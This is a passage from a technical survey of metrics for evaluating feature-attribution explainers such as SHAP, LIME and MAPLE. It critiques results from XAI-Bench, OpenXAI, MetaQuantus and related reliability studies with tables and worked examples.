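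However, the model does use the "irrelevant" feature $x_1$, which alone would determine the output if $x_2$ were 1 and $x_3$ and $x_4$ were 0. Learning that $x_1 = 0$ doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value reflects this. The two definitions measure different things, so the Shapley value can still be right about how $x_1$ affects the output on average. But the example shows that the feature with the largest Shapley value can make no difference to the prediction when changed alone, even when changing any of the other three would flip the output. Faithfulness correlation would detect this, because it measures those individual changes.

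Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant boolean functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, though, and the problem affected only about 10% of the roughly one million predictions. An irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value in 1.9% of the functions but only 0.16% of the predictions. These figures weight every possible function equally, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in models trained on real data.

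## XAI-Bench: five metrics applied to the same explainers

The four-feature example shows that the metrics can disagree, but it is a single prediction chosen for that purpose. XAI-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, applies faithfulness correlation, monotonicity, ROAR, Shapley correlation and infidelity to the same explainers on trained models. Its results date from 2021 and come from small models with few features, so they are more useful for comparing the metrics than for choosing an explainer today.

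The basic datasets have five features drawn from a multivariate normal distribution. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, which the user sets. The labels can be linear, piecewise constant, piecewise linear or "nonlinear additive". The last kind is

$$y = \sin(x_1) + |x_2| + x_3^2 + e^{x_4},$$

rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The fifth feature has no effect on the label, but it is correlated with the features that do. Liu and colleagues train a linear regression, a decision tree or a neural network on 1,000 rows and explain its predictions for 100 others. As a control, they also score random attributions drawn from a standard normal distribution. The main text reports averages over ten trials, although the appendix mentions three runs.

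### Results for a neural network

The table gives the scores for a neural network trained on the nonlinear additive data with $\rho = 0.5$. Lower is better for infidelity, and higher is better for the other metrics.

| Metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.110 |
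| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.562 |
| ROAR | 0.380 | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.329 |
| Shapley correlation | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.014 | −0.127 |
| Infidelity | 0.114 | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.126 |

SHAPR comes first on faithfulness correlation, ROAR and Shapley correlation. Its lead over SHAP on ROAR is only 0.010, which means little when the standard deviation across trials is 0.054. Its lead on Shapley correlation is much clearer, but that metric's target is the conditional Shapley value, which SHAPR is designed to estimate. SHAPR has a better claim to being the most consistent explainer across the five metrics than MAPLE, which Liu and colleagues single out. SHAPR never ranks below third, while MAPLE is fourth on both faithfulness correlation and Shapley correlation.

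L2X is second on infidelity but no better than random on faithfulness correlation. It scores low elsewhere because it has to train its own model, and the benchmark gave it 1,000 examples, whereas the original version used a million. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it often did not perform well with so few.

L2X may have beaten random attributions on infidelity just because its attributions are small. As adapted for the benchmark, it returns non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so with five features they average 0.2. The random attributions are typically much larger. Without rescaling, their expected infidelity is the mean squared change in output plus the mean squared length of the perturbation. An attribution of all zeros has only the first term, so on average it always beats the random control.

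Infidelity also treats each attribution as a rate per unit of the feature. This puts explainers like SHAP at a disadvantage, because their values already include the size of the change. MAPLE may have come first because it fits a linear model to the feature values, so its coefficients suit the formula. LIME also returns coefficients, but by default they describe the effect of keeping a feature within a range of values, not the effect per unit.

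breakDown is first on monotonicity and last on Shapley correlation, as attribution C was in the four-feature example. Liu and colleagues explain the first result by breakDown's greedy choice of the feature with the greatest effect on the output. However, all the monotonicity scores are close to the random control's, and breakDown's lead over SHAPR is only 0.012, about half a standard deviation.

breakDown's Shapley correlation of −0.127 is suspicious. The labels are a sum of separate effects, and if the network learned this, the order in which breakDown adds the features hardly matters. Its values should then be close to the interventional Shapley values that SHAP estimates, and its score close to SHAP's 0.810. A score near zero suggests an error in running breakDown or reading its output, such as matching its values to the wrong features. The published tables can't confirm this, but someone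 could check with the public *XAI-Bench* code, which lets users choose the explainer, the metric and $\rho$.

### Simulated wine and forest-fire data

Liu and colleagues also built datasets that imitate real ones. The wine data contain 4,898 wines with 11 measured features and a quality rating. They generated normally distributed features with the same covariances as those of the real wines, and labelled each artificial wine using a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real data. Because the conditional distribution of the generated features is known, they could compute all five metrics. They did the same for forest fires, using 12 features and the area burned as the label.

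To check how well the simulated wine data matches the real data, XAI-Bench compared explanations of models trained on each. The mean squared difference was between 0.009 and 0.052 for SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, compared with 1.988 for random attributions. L2X had the smallest differences, at 0.0009 or less. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because two independent lists from a standard normal distribution have an expected squared difference of 2 whatever the data, and explainers that return small numbers will always look similar by comparison. XAI-Bench also made a more direct check by comparing the distributions of the features and labels. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum), the average difference between real and simulated features was 0.20 for wine and 0.17 for forest fires.

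These are the scores for a decision tree on the simulated wine data:

| Metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.007 | 0.534 | 0.528 | 0.368 | 0.034 | −0.030 | −0.042 |
| Monotonicity | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.547 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.493 |
| ROAR | 0.698 | 0.780 | 0.549 | 0.738 | 0.818 | 0.664 | 0.625 |
| Shapley correlation | 0.004 | 0.825 | 0.945 | 0.745 | 0.685 | −0.108 | −0.064 |
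| Infidelity | 0.353 | 0.234 | 0.212 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.365 |

breakDown is now last on monotonicity and below random, so its greedy rule doesn't reliably give it an advantage on that metric.

SHAPR's result is the strangest, because it has the highest Shapley correlation (0.945) but the lowest ROAR score (0.549), well below the 0.698 of random attributions. SHAP has a Shapley correlation of 0.825 and a ROAR score of 0.780. Two lists that have correlations of 0.945 and 0.825 with a third must have a correlation of at least 0.59 with each other, so SHAP and SHAPR probably gave fairly similar attributions, yet SHAP scored above random on ROAR and SHAPR scored below it. Liu and colleagues don't comment on this. Treating lower ROAR scores as better wouldn't resolve the problem, because SHAP, LIME and MAPLE would then all be worse than random.

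The benchmark gives two definitions of ROAR, and the scores for random attributions help to show which one it used. If ROAR were the fraction of correctly ordered steps, random attributions should score about one half, as they do on monotonicity (0.525, 0.529 and 0.537 on the three datasets). Their ROAR scores are 0.380, 0.698 and 0.575, so the published figures are more likely areas under a curve. Since the tables treat higher scores as better, the curve presumably shows something that grows as features are removed, such as the retrained model's error.

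On the forest-fire data, again with a decision tree, SHAP did best on faithfulness correlation (0.571), Shapley correlation (0.870) and infidelity (0.075). LIME did best on monotonicity, and MAPLE did best on ROAR (0.696). The published results for this dataset don't include SHAPR. MAPLE's scores differed widely between two of the metrics, with 0.804 on Shapley correlation but only 0.080 on faithfulness correlation.

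### How far the metrics agree

We can measure agreement between two metrics by ranking the explainers on each, leaving out the random control, and calculating the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The table compares faithfulness correlation with each of the other metrics. The first two columns include six explainers, and the last includes five.

| Faithfulness correlation compared with | Neural network, $\rho = 0.5$ | Simulated wine | Simulated forest fires |
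|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley correlation | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| ROAR | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Monotonicity | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Infidelity | −0.09 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The last two columns don't support the grouping in the first, where faithfulness correlation, ROAR and Shapley correlation seem to measure much the same thing, and monotonicity and infidelity seem to measure something else. On the simulated real data, monotonicity agrees closely with faithfulness correlation and ROAR doesn't. The first column also differs from the others in its model, labels and number of features, so we can't tell which of these caused the change.

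Six explainers are too few for most of these figures to mean much. Two random orderings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about 24% of the time. A single explainer can also change the result. Leaving out L2X raises the correlation between faithfulness and infidelity in the first column from −0.09 to 0.40, and leaving out MAPLE as well raises it to 1.00. Leaving out breakDown raises the correlation with monotonicity from 0.09 to 0.50. The apparent disagreement between the metrics therefore depends heavily on two doubtful sets of scores, since L2X had too little training data and the benchmark may have mishandled breakDown.

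The correlation of 0.94 is harder to attribute to chance, because random orderings would reach it less than 1% of the time and the same two metrics agree reasonably well on the other datasets. But the correlation partly reflects the choice of explainers. SHAP and SHAPR both estimate Shapley values, and L2X and breakDown are near zero on both metrics, so much of the agreement comes from separating explainers that worked from ones that didn't. It is less clear whether the metrics would agree on two good explainers. On the wine data, for example, SHAP scores slightly higher than SHAPR on faithfulness correlation but much lower on Shapley correlation.

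### Scores fall as features become more correlated

Liu and colleagues varied $\rho$ from 0 to 0.99 and found that faithfulness correlation generally fell as $\rho$ rose. With a neural network trained on the linear data, most explainers scored above 0.9 when the features were independent. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at $\rho = 0.99$. MAPLE was fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data. Scores also depended on the type of model. On the piecewise constant data, most explainers did well with a linear regression up to $\rho = 0.75$, but MAPLE did much worse with a decision tree.

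The printed formula for faithfulness correlation compares signed attributions with absolute changes in output. Under that formula, a perfect explainer would average about zero on the linear data with independent features, because reversing the sign of every feature reverses every attribution but leaves the absolute changes the same. The scores above 0.9 mean that the benchmark's code must treat signs consistently, so the published scores seem to be free of the formula's problem with negative attributions.

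Some of the decline must come from the metric, although Liu and colleagues describe it as explainers becoming less faithful. With five features and $\rho = 0.99$, any four features predict about 99% of the variance of the fifth. Removing a feature by conditional expectation then changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times the small part of its value that the other features don't predict, and that part is almost unrelated to the value itself. An attribution equal to each weight times its feature's value describes the model correctly, but its faithfulness correlation would average close to zero. With the interventional expectation, which the benchmark also supports, the same attribution would score 1.00 at any $\rho$. Running both versions would show how much of the decline is due to the explainers.

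### Later uses of the benchmark

Geada and colleagues added their own versions of LIME and SHAP to XAI-Bench and compared them with the official ones. They used nine combinations of model and dataset and seven metrics, because they split both ROAR and the Shapley metric into two. Their LIME scored better than the official version in 36 of the 63 comparisons, and their SHAP in 37. Two equally good versions would each score better in about 31.5, give or take four even if the comparisons were independent, so neither total shows a clear improvement. Their LIME did best on the two Shapley metrics, and without those 18 comparisons it scored better in 22 of 45, or about half. The gain in speed is clearer, as their LIME ran 1.8 to 3.7 times as fast as the official version.

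Zhuo and Ge used the benchmark to test IG² on a neural network with five independent features. Because the features are independent, the conditional and interventional expectations are the same, so the choice between them can't explain any disagreement between the metrics. The metrics still disagreed considerably. Kernel SHAP had the best Shapley correlation but the lowest ROAR score of the six explainers, 0.340, barely above the 0.332 for random attributions. IG² had the highest ROAR score, 0.377, but tied for the worst infidelity, at 0.021. The rank correlation between faithfulness and Shapley correlation was only 0.60.

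The baseline probably accounts for some of the differences. Expected IG, which takes its baselines from the data, did much better on faithfulness correlation than integrated gradients with a zero baseline. In these data, the third feature's contribution to the label is $2\cos(\pi x_3)$ rounded to an integer, which is highest when $x_3 = 0$, so an explainer with a zero baseline rarely gives this feature a positive attribution. The benchmark instead compares the output with an average over the data, so the feature often has a positive effect. Zhuo and Ge take the result as evidence that baselines from the data are effective, but it also reflects how the benchmark removes features.

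### Does the trained model follow the synthetic data?

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a competing benchmark, criticises XAI-Bench's synthetic data. Following earlier work by Faber and colleagues, it argues that a model trained on such data may not use the features that generated the labels. If the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C and B with D, a model could predict accurately from C and D. An explainer that correctly reported this would look wrong to anyone who took A and B as the right answer.

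This is a good reason not to treat the labelling formula as the correct explanation, but none of XAI-Bench's five metrics treats it that way. Each metric uses the trained model's outputs, or those of retrained copies for ROAR, and the exact Shapley values are those of the trained model. If the model relied on C and D, its outputs would reflect that.

A weaker version of the objection applies, because the published scores use the conditional expectation, which assigns some credit to correlated features that the model ignores. An explainer that correctly credited only C and D could therefore score lower.

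OpenXAI generates its own data, called SynthGauss, whose rows fall into well-separated clusters. Within each cluster the features are independent, and a fixed set of features with fixed weights determines the label. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on these data will follow this intended explanation. Because features within a cluster are independent, SynthGauss can't show how explainers handle correlation there, whereas XAI-Bench varies it. The clusters also cause a problem for explainers that fill in missing features from the whole dataset, because combining values from two distant clusters can produce an input that belongs to neither. A model's accuracy on the real clusters is weak evidence about its output on such an input.

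*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids training by pairing each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model that has perfect accuracy and works in a known way, such as through a particular interaction between features. It justifies this by the Rashomon effect, in which many different models can fit the same data equally well, as $f$ and $g$ do in the four-feature example. With a handcrafted model, we know which of them the explainer is explaining. The method doesn't try to reproduce real-world conditions, so an explainer that passes may still fail on a trained network.

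## Tests of the metrics themselves

When metrics give conflicting results for the same explainers, as they do in XAI-Bench, we have to decide which metric to trust. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which explainer is most faithful. Some researchers have therefore tested the metrics themselves, usually without knowing the correct attribution.

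These tests mostly measure reliability (how consistent a metric's results are) rather than validity (whether the metric measures what it is supposed to measure). A metric that scored each explainer by the number of letters in its name would produce the same ranking every time, but it wouldn't measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues similarly point out that a faithfulness metric can reliably measure a badly specified requirement. Reliability tests can still rule metrics out, because a metric whose results are mostly random can't be valid.

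### Consistency across images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed their tests from psychology, where several raters may give the same set of tests to one person. They treated each image as a rater and each explainer as a test. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images using the size of the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network. As a control, they used an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network.

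The tests covered faithfulness correlation, estimated from 100 random pixels, and the average drop in output as up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels were removed. Removal started with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels, which were replaced with either the dataset mean or random colours. The tests excluded ROAR because it can't score a single attribution and takes too much computation.

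Their first measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is how much the rankings of the explainers differ between images and $D_e$ is how much they would differ by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. With thousands of images, the usual version for ranked data is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. The table gives alpha for the four explainers without the control.

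| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Highest-ranked first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Highest-ranked first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-ranked first, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Lowest-ranked first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. Including the edge filter raised the highest value only to 0.48. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a metric's average scores are a poor guide to which explainer will do best on a new image.

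The low values don't prove that the metrics are at fault, because the best explainer may vary from image to image. In the four-feature example, the methods behind A, B and C disagree at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ but all return $(3, 0, 0, 1)$ at $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, so a correct metric would have to score them differently on the first input and equally on the second. A valid metric therefore doesn't have to rank explainers identically on every image, though an identical ranking would make it easier to choose one. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses this test, treats an identical ranking as the ideal.

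The second measure is whether an image that scores high with one explainer also scores high with the others. The average correlation between explainers was 0.47 to 0.67 for removing the highest-ranked pixels first, and 0.13 to 0.18 for faithfulness correlation. Tomsett and colleagues count a high correlation as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that the score depends mainly on the image and little on the attribution.

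The third measure, agreement between metrics, gives some support to this suspicion. A good attribution should cause a large drop when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and a small drop when the lowest-ranked are removed first, so if the metrics agreed, the two drops would be negatively correlated. The correlation was positive for every explainer, ranging from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. The images where SHAP did well on one test were therefore mostly those where it did badly on the other. This is most likely because some images lose their predicted class after almost any change, while others keep it after most changes.

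### Disagreements in the averages

Averaging over all 10,000 images gave very precise scores, but the rankings still depended on the order in which pixels were removed and the colour that replaced them. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with the mean colour and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, and gradient times input scored worst.

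The edge filter's success is a serious problem because the filter would return the same attribution for any network. Tomsett and colleagues think it did well because it gives low scores to large areas of a single colour, such as sky, which contain little information about the class. They also found that negative attributions worsened the results of SHAP and gradient times input when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. The network's confidence was above 0.99 on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the predicted class could hardly raise the output. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both explainers did better than random.

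Part of the reversal could occur even if both metrics worked perfectly. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first produces an insertion curve in reverse, and C was best on insertion but worst on deletion because $x_2$ and $x_3$ are interchangeable. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and present their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are.

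### Adding noise and scrambling the network

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test whether a metric is robust to minor changes and sensitive to disruptive ones. Their framework, MetaQuantus, makes both kinds of change by adding noise to the input or the network's weights. A minor change adds too little noise to alter the predicted class, while a disruptive change adds enough to alter it.

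The overall score averages four numbers. The first two come from a statistical test that compares a metric's scores before and after a change. They are the p-value for minor changes and one minus the p-value for disruptive changes. The third is the share of explainers that keep the same rank after a minor change. The fourth is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive change.

The table gives the ImageNet results for two faithfulness metrics. Results for changes to the input are before the slash, and results for changes to the weights are after it. The last column gives the values we would expect from a metric that returned random numbers.

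| Measure | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion curve | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores after a minor change | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Different scores after a disruptive change | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Same rank after a minor change | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Worse score after a disruptive change | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Overall | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

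Hedström and colleagues conclude that the deletion curve is more reliable than faithfulness correlation. It is more worrying that faithfulness correlation did hardly any better than random numbers. This version of the metric removes random groups of pixels, so some of its instability may come from using too few groups.

The overall score can underrate a good metric. If a minor change moves the metric's scores up and down at random, the p-value averages 0.5 however small the movements are, so a very good metric would score about 0.875 instead of 1. A metric whose scores all fell by a negligible amount would do worse, because the test responds more to the consistency of the changes than to their size.

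Second, a faithfulness score need not change when the network is scrambled. MetaQuantus computes a new attribution for the scrambled network and scores it against that network, and the new attribution may be accurate. For example, removing one feature at a time gives a faithfulness correlation of 1.00 for any model, as long as the explainer and the metric use the same baseline. A score of 1.00 would be correct for both the original and the scrambled network, but MetaQuantus would penalise the metric because its score didn't change. A scrambled network may also give the original class a lower probability before any features are removed, which alters the deletion curve regardless of the attribution.

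MetaQuantus covered ten metrics, including max-sensitivity, but not infidelity, ROAR or monotonicity. We therefore can't use the results for faithfulness correlation and deletion curves to judge how reliable those three are.

### A comparison on 32 tabular datasets

Tomsett et al. and Hedström et al. studied images. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino et al. (2026) tested two of the same kinds of metric on 32 tabular datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, as attribution A does. For each dataset, they explained up to five inputs per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three got wrong.

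Pereira and colleagues grouped the results by model accuracy. Average faithfulness correlation ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across the groups for feature ablation, from 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, and from −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. They acknowledge that feature ablation has an advantage because it perturbs inputs in much the same way as the metric. They attribute LIME's erratic scores to its neighbourhood size. They fixed this at one value, so another setting might have given different results.

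The three explainers had similar deletion scores, with averages never more than 0.041 apart within a group. All three averages were about 0.3 in the group with the most accurate models and 0.44 to 0.64 in the others, so the model and dataset affected this score much more than the explainer did. Feature ablation was narrowly best in nine of the ten groups of correctly classified inputs, but in only five of the ten groups of misclassified ones.

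### Models with similar accuracy

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, test explanations by checking relations that they expect to hold between attributions and predictions. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and the quality of red wines, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then explained 50 predictions with SHAP and LIME, moved features by a fixed amount, and recorded how often each relation failed:

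| Expected relation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature has more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, moving it shifts both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | – |
| Features with attributions near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
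| The top two effects are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The dash means that LIME almost always chose the same top feature for every wine model. This could be because one feature really dominates, or because LIME hides differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open.

They treat a failed relation as a reason to investigate, since it doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer is wrong. This caution is important for SHAP because the first, fourth and fifth relations test the effect of a small change, whereas SHAP compares the prediction with an average. These relations can therefore fail without any error in the SHAP values.

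The third relation can fail even when both explanations are correct. Attribution B ranks $x_1$ first for $f$, and attribution C ranks $x_2$ first for $g$. Both are exact Shapley values with a zero baseline. But changing $x_1$ has the same effect on both models, so $f$ is no more sensitive than $g$ to $f$'s top feature. If the two comparisons in this relation were independent coin flips, it would fail 75% of the time, which is close to the rate Spieker and colleagues observed. They infer that differences between explanations of similar models often come from the explainer. They may be right, but these failures don't establish it, because faithful explanations can fail the relation too.

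### Comparing attributions with a known answer

Reliability tests would be less necessary if we knew the correct attributions. *OpenXAI*, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, includes six ways of comparing an attribution with one treated as correct. Four measure the share of top-ranked features that the two attributions have in common, counting either all shared features or only those that match in rank, in sign, or in both. The other two are the Spearman correlation and the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order.

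For logistic regressions, the answer is the model's own coefficients. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with them:

| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.002 |
| Adult Income | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.003 |
| German Credit | 1.000 | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.920 | −0.053 | −0.006 |
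| Synthetic data | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.008 |

Agarwal and colleagues say results like these can reveal explainers' limitations. But the gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to its coefficients, so the gradient method was certain to get a perfect score. Integrated gradients also scored 1.000, because Agarwal and colleagues ran it without the final multiplication by each feature's distance from the baseline. SHAP values include that distance, so they can correctly describe how a prediction differs from the reference and still rank features very differently from the coefficients. The test therefore shows which explainers report coefficients, and coefficients are only one way to define importance.

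*OpenXAI* also measures how much the predicted probability changes when it adds small amounts of noise to the top-ranked features. On the HELOC logistic regression, the gradient scored 0.076, SHAP 0.045 and random attributions 0.039. This test shares an assumption with the first, so the result is weaker confirmation than it seems. In a linear model, the effect of a small amount of noise depends on the coefficients, as in the analysis by Picard and colleagues, so a ranking by coefficients does well on both tests. The order can also change with the model. For a neural network on German Credit, SHAP scored 0.063 and the gradient 0.056.

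Judging attributions against the formula that generated the data is riskier than judging them against the coefficients of the trained model, because the model may not have learned that formula. Suppose a designer generates labels with $g$, but training produces $f$, which fits the data equally well. Attribution C has a Spearman correlation of 1.00 with the answer from $g$, $(3, 4, 0, 1)$, and B has one of 0.32, although C misses the role of $x_3$ in $f$.

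The synthetic data in *OpenXAI* have independent features to prevent this, but the supporting theorem covers only the most accurate model. On these data, the logistic regression was 82% accurate and the neural network 90%, so the theorem can't apply to the logistic regression. Tomsett and colleagues instead generated images from simple rules so that they knew the correct attributions. They had to use very simple models, and the results didn't resemble those from more complex ones.

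### What more data would settle

Some disagreements are sampling noise. If the rankings from individual images have an average correlation of $\alpha$, the average rankings from two separate sets of $k$ images should have a correlation of about

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}.$$

By this formula, Tomsett and colleagues would need about 32 images for a correlation of 0.95 when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced first with the mean colour ($\alpha = 0.37$), and 127 with random colours ($\alpha = 0.13$). For faithfulness correlation with the mean colour ($\alpha = 0.04$), they would need 456. A low alpha therefore makes a metric unsuitable for choosing an explainer for one image, but a few hundred images can still give a stable average ranking.

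Infidelity has a second source of noise, the choice of perturbations. On $f$, with random subsets of features, the true scores are 2 for B and 4 for A, where lower is better. If we estimate the scores from ten subsets, A wrongly gets the better score about 22% of the time. With 100 subsets, this happens less than 1% of the time. Comparing attributions for one prediction therefore requires enough subsets, and using more images is not a substitute.

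ROAR scores also vary between training runs. On the XAI-Bench neural network, SHAPR's lead over SHAP was much smaller than this variation. If the two explainers' scores varied independently, a lead of that size would need about 230 trials to exceed twice its standard error. Comparing whole metrics would also require more explainers than XAI-Bench ranked.

Other disagreements would remain with unlimited data. The two removal orders gave opposite rankings over 10,000 images, and changing the replacement colour changed which explainer came first. SHAP's correlation of 0.291 with the HELOC coefficients has a standard error of only 0.01, so more predictions would only give a more precise estimate of the same gap. On $f$, A will always have lower infidelity than B when we remove one feature at a time and higher infidelity when we remove random subsets.

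## Why the metrics rank explainers differently, and how to choose one

Every score for the model $f$ is calculated exactly, so sampling noise can't explain why the metrics disagree about attributions A, B and C. The table lists the scores, with the best in each row in bold. For the fraction of ordered steps, the table follows XAI-Bench's description because the printed formula reverses the ranking.

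| Metric | Better | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, one feature removed | higher | **1.00** | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Faithfulness correlation, two removed | higher | 0.38 | **0.65** | 0.29 |
| Faithfulness correlation, three removed | higher | −0.33 | **0.58** | 0.26 |
| Deletion curve | lower | 4.33 | **3.67** | 5.67 |
| Insertion curve | higher | 5.00 | 5.67 | **6.33** |
| Monotonicity, pass/fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
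| Monotonicity, ordered steps | higher | 2/3 | 1/3 | **1** |
| Monotonicity, rank correlation | higher | **1.00** | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| ROAR | lower | 0.63 | **0.45** | 0.76 |
| DiffROAR | higher | −0.05 | **0.31** | 0.10 |
| Infidelity, one feature removed | lower | **0** | 2 | 4 |
| Infidelity, random subsets | lower | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Infidelity, all four removed | lower | 16 | **0** | **0** |
| Infidelity, $x_2$ and $x_3$ kept together | lower | 8 | **0** | **0** |
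| Shapley correlation | higher | 0.58 | **1.00** | 0.45 |

B ranks first most often, but the count means little because several rows are versions of the same metric. Looking at which choices change the order is more useful.

A drops from first to last on faithfulness correlation when we remove features together instead of one at a time, because it doesn't capture the joint effect of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

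C comes last when features are deleted and first when they are added, because it ranks one of these two interchangeable features first and the other last.

Some metrics also depend on the size of the attributions, while others use only their pattern or order. If we divide B by four, its correlations and curves stay the same, but its infidelity for random subsets rises from 2 to 7.5, which is worse than A's 4.

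Retraining doesn't change the order on $f$, where the deletion curve and ROAR both rank B first, A second and C third. Retraining does change the order on $g$, the model that ignores $x_3$. C has the best possible deletion curve on $g$, with outputs of 4, 1 and 0, but comes last on ROAR because the retrained model can use $x_3$ in place of $x_2$.

The ranking also depends on how many feature orders a metric uses. The insertion curve and the fraction of ordered steps add features only in the order the attribution gives, and C scores best on both. Exact Shapley values average over all 24 orders. In half of them $x_3$ comes before $x_2$ and gets the credit, so C's zero for $x_3$ is an error when compared with the Shapley values.

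All these results also depend on what replaces a removed feature. For example, drawing $x_2$ and $x_3$ from different rows of the data is enough to put A ahead of B on Shapley correlation.

The metrics therefore correspond to different questions:

| Metric | Question |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Do larger attributions go with larger drops when we remove features, alone or in groups? |
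| Deletion curve | How fast does the output fall if we remove the top-ranked features first? |
| Insertion curve | How fast does the output recover if we restore the top-ranked features first? |
| Monotonicity, pass/fail | Does the output ever fall as we restore features with positive attributions, lowest first? |
| Monotonicity, ordered steps | Does each feature we add change the output more than the next one? |
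| Monotonicity, rank correlation | Do higher-ranked features leave the prediction more uncertain when we don't know their values? |
| ROAR | How much worse do new models predict without the top-ranked features? |
| DiffROAR | How much better do new models predict from the top-ranked features than from the bottom-ranked ones? |
| Infidelity | How accurately do the attributions predict the size of each change in output? |
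| Shapley correlation | How closely does the attribution follow the exact Shapley values? |

### The three parts of an evaluation

Shanklin and colleagues propose a common way of writing such metrics down. An evaluation has three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which we run the model. The assessment rule uses the model's original output and its output on an altered input to decide how far the result favours the explanation. The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. For an explanation $e$,

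$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution from which we draw each comparison $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment rule and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of them are:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
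| Infidelity | random perturbations | squared error of the predicted drop, with a minus sign | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of a fixed size removed | the actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | Pearson correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the top-ranked features removed | the drop in output | mean (of one comparison) |
| Insertion curve | growing sets of top-ranked features restored | the output | mean |

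The table also shows that infidelity and faithfulness correlation test every explainer on the same altered inputs and use the attribution only for scoring, whereas in comprehensiveness and the curves, the attribution determines how the inputs are altered. An explainer can then score better if its attribution produces inputs on which the model behaves oddly, which is a particular risk when those inputs are off-distribution.

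The scheme covers only tests of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input. Describing ROAR would require another part that specifies how the new models are trained. Shanklin and colleagues don't express monotonicity or Shapley correlation in the scheme either, but both use a fixed model and could probably be added.

### Rank non-equivalence

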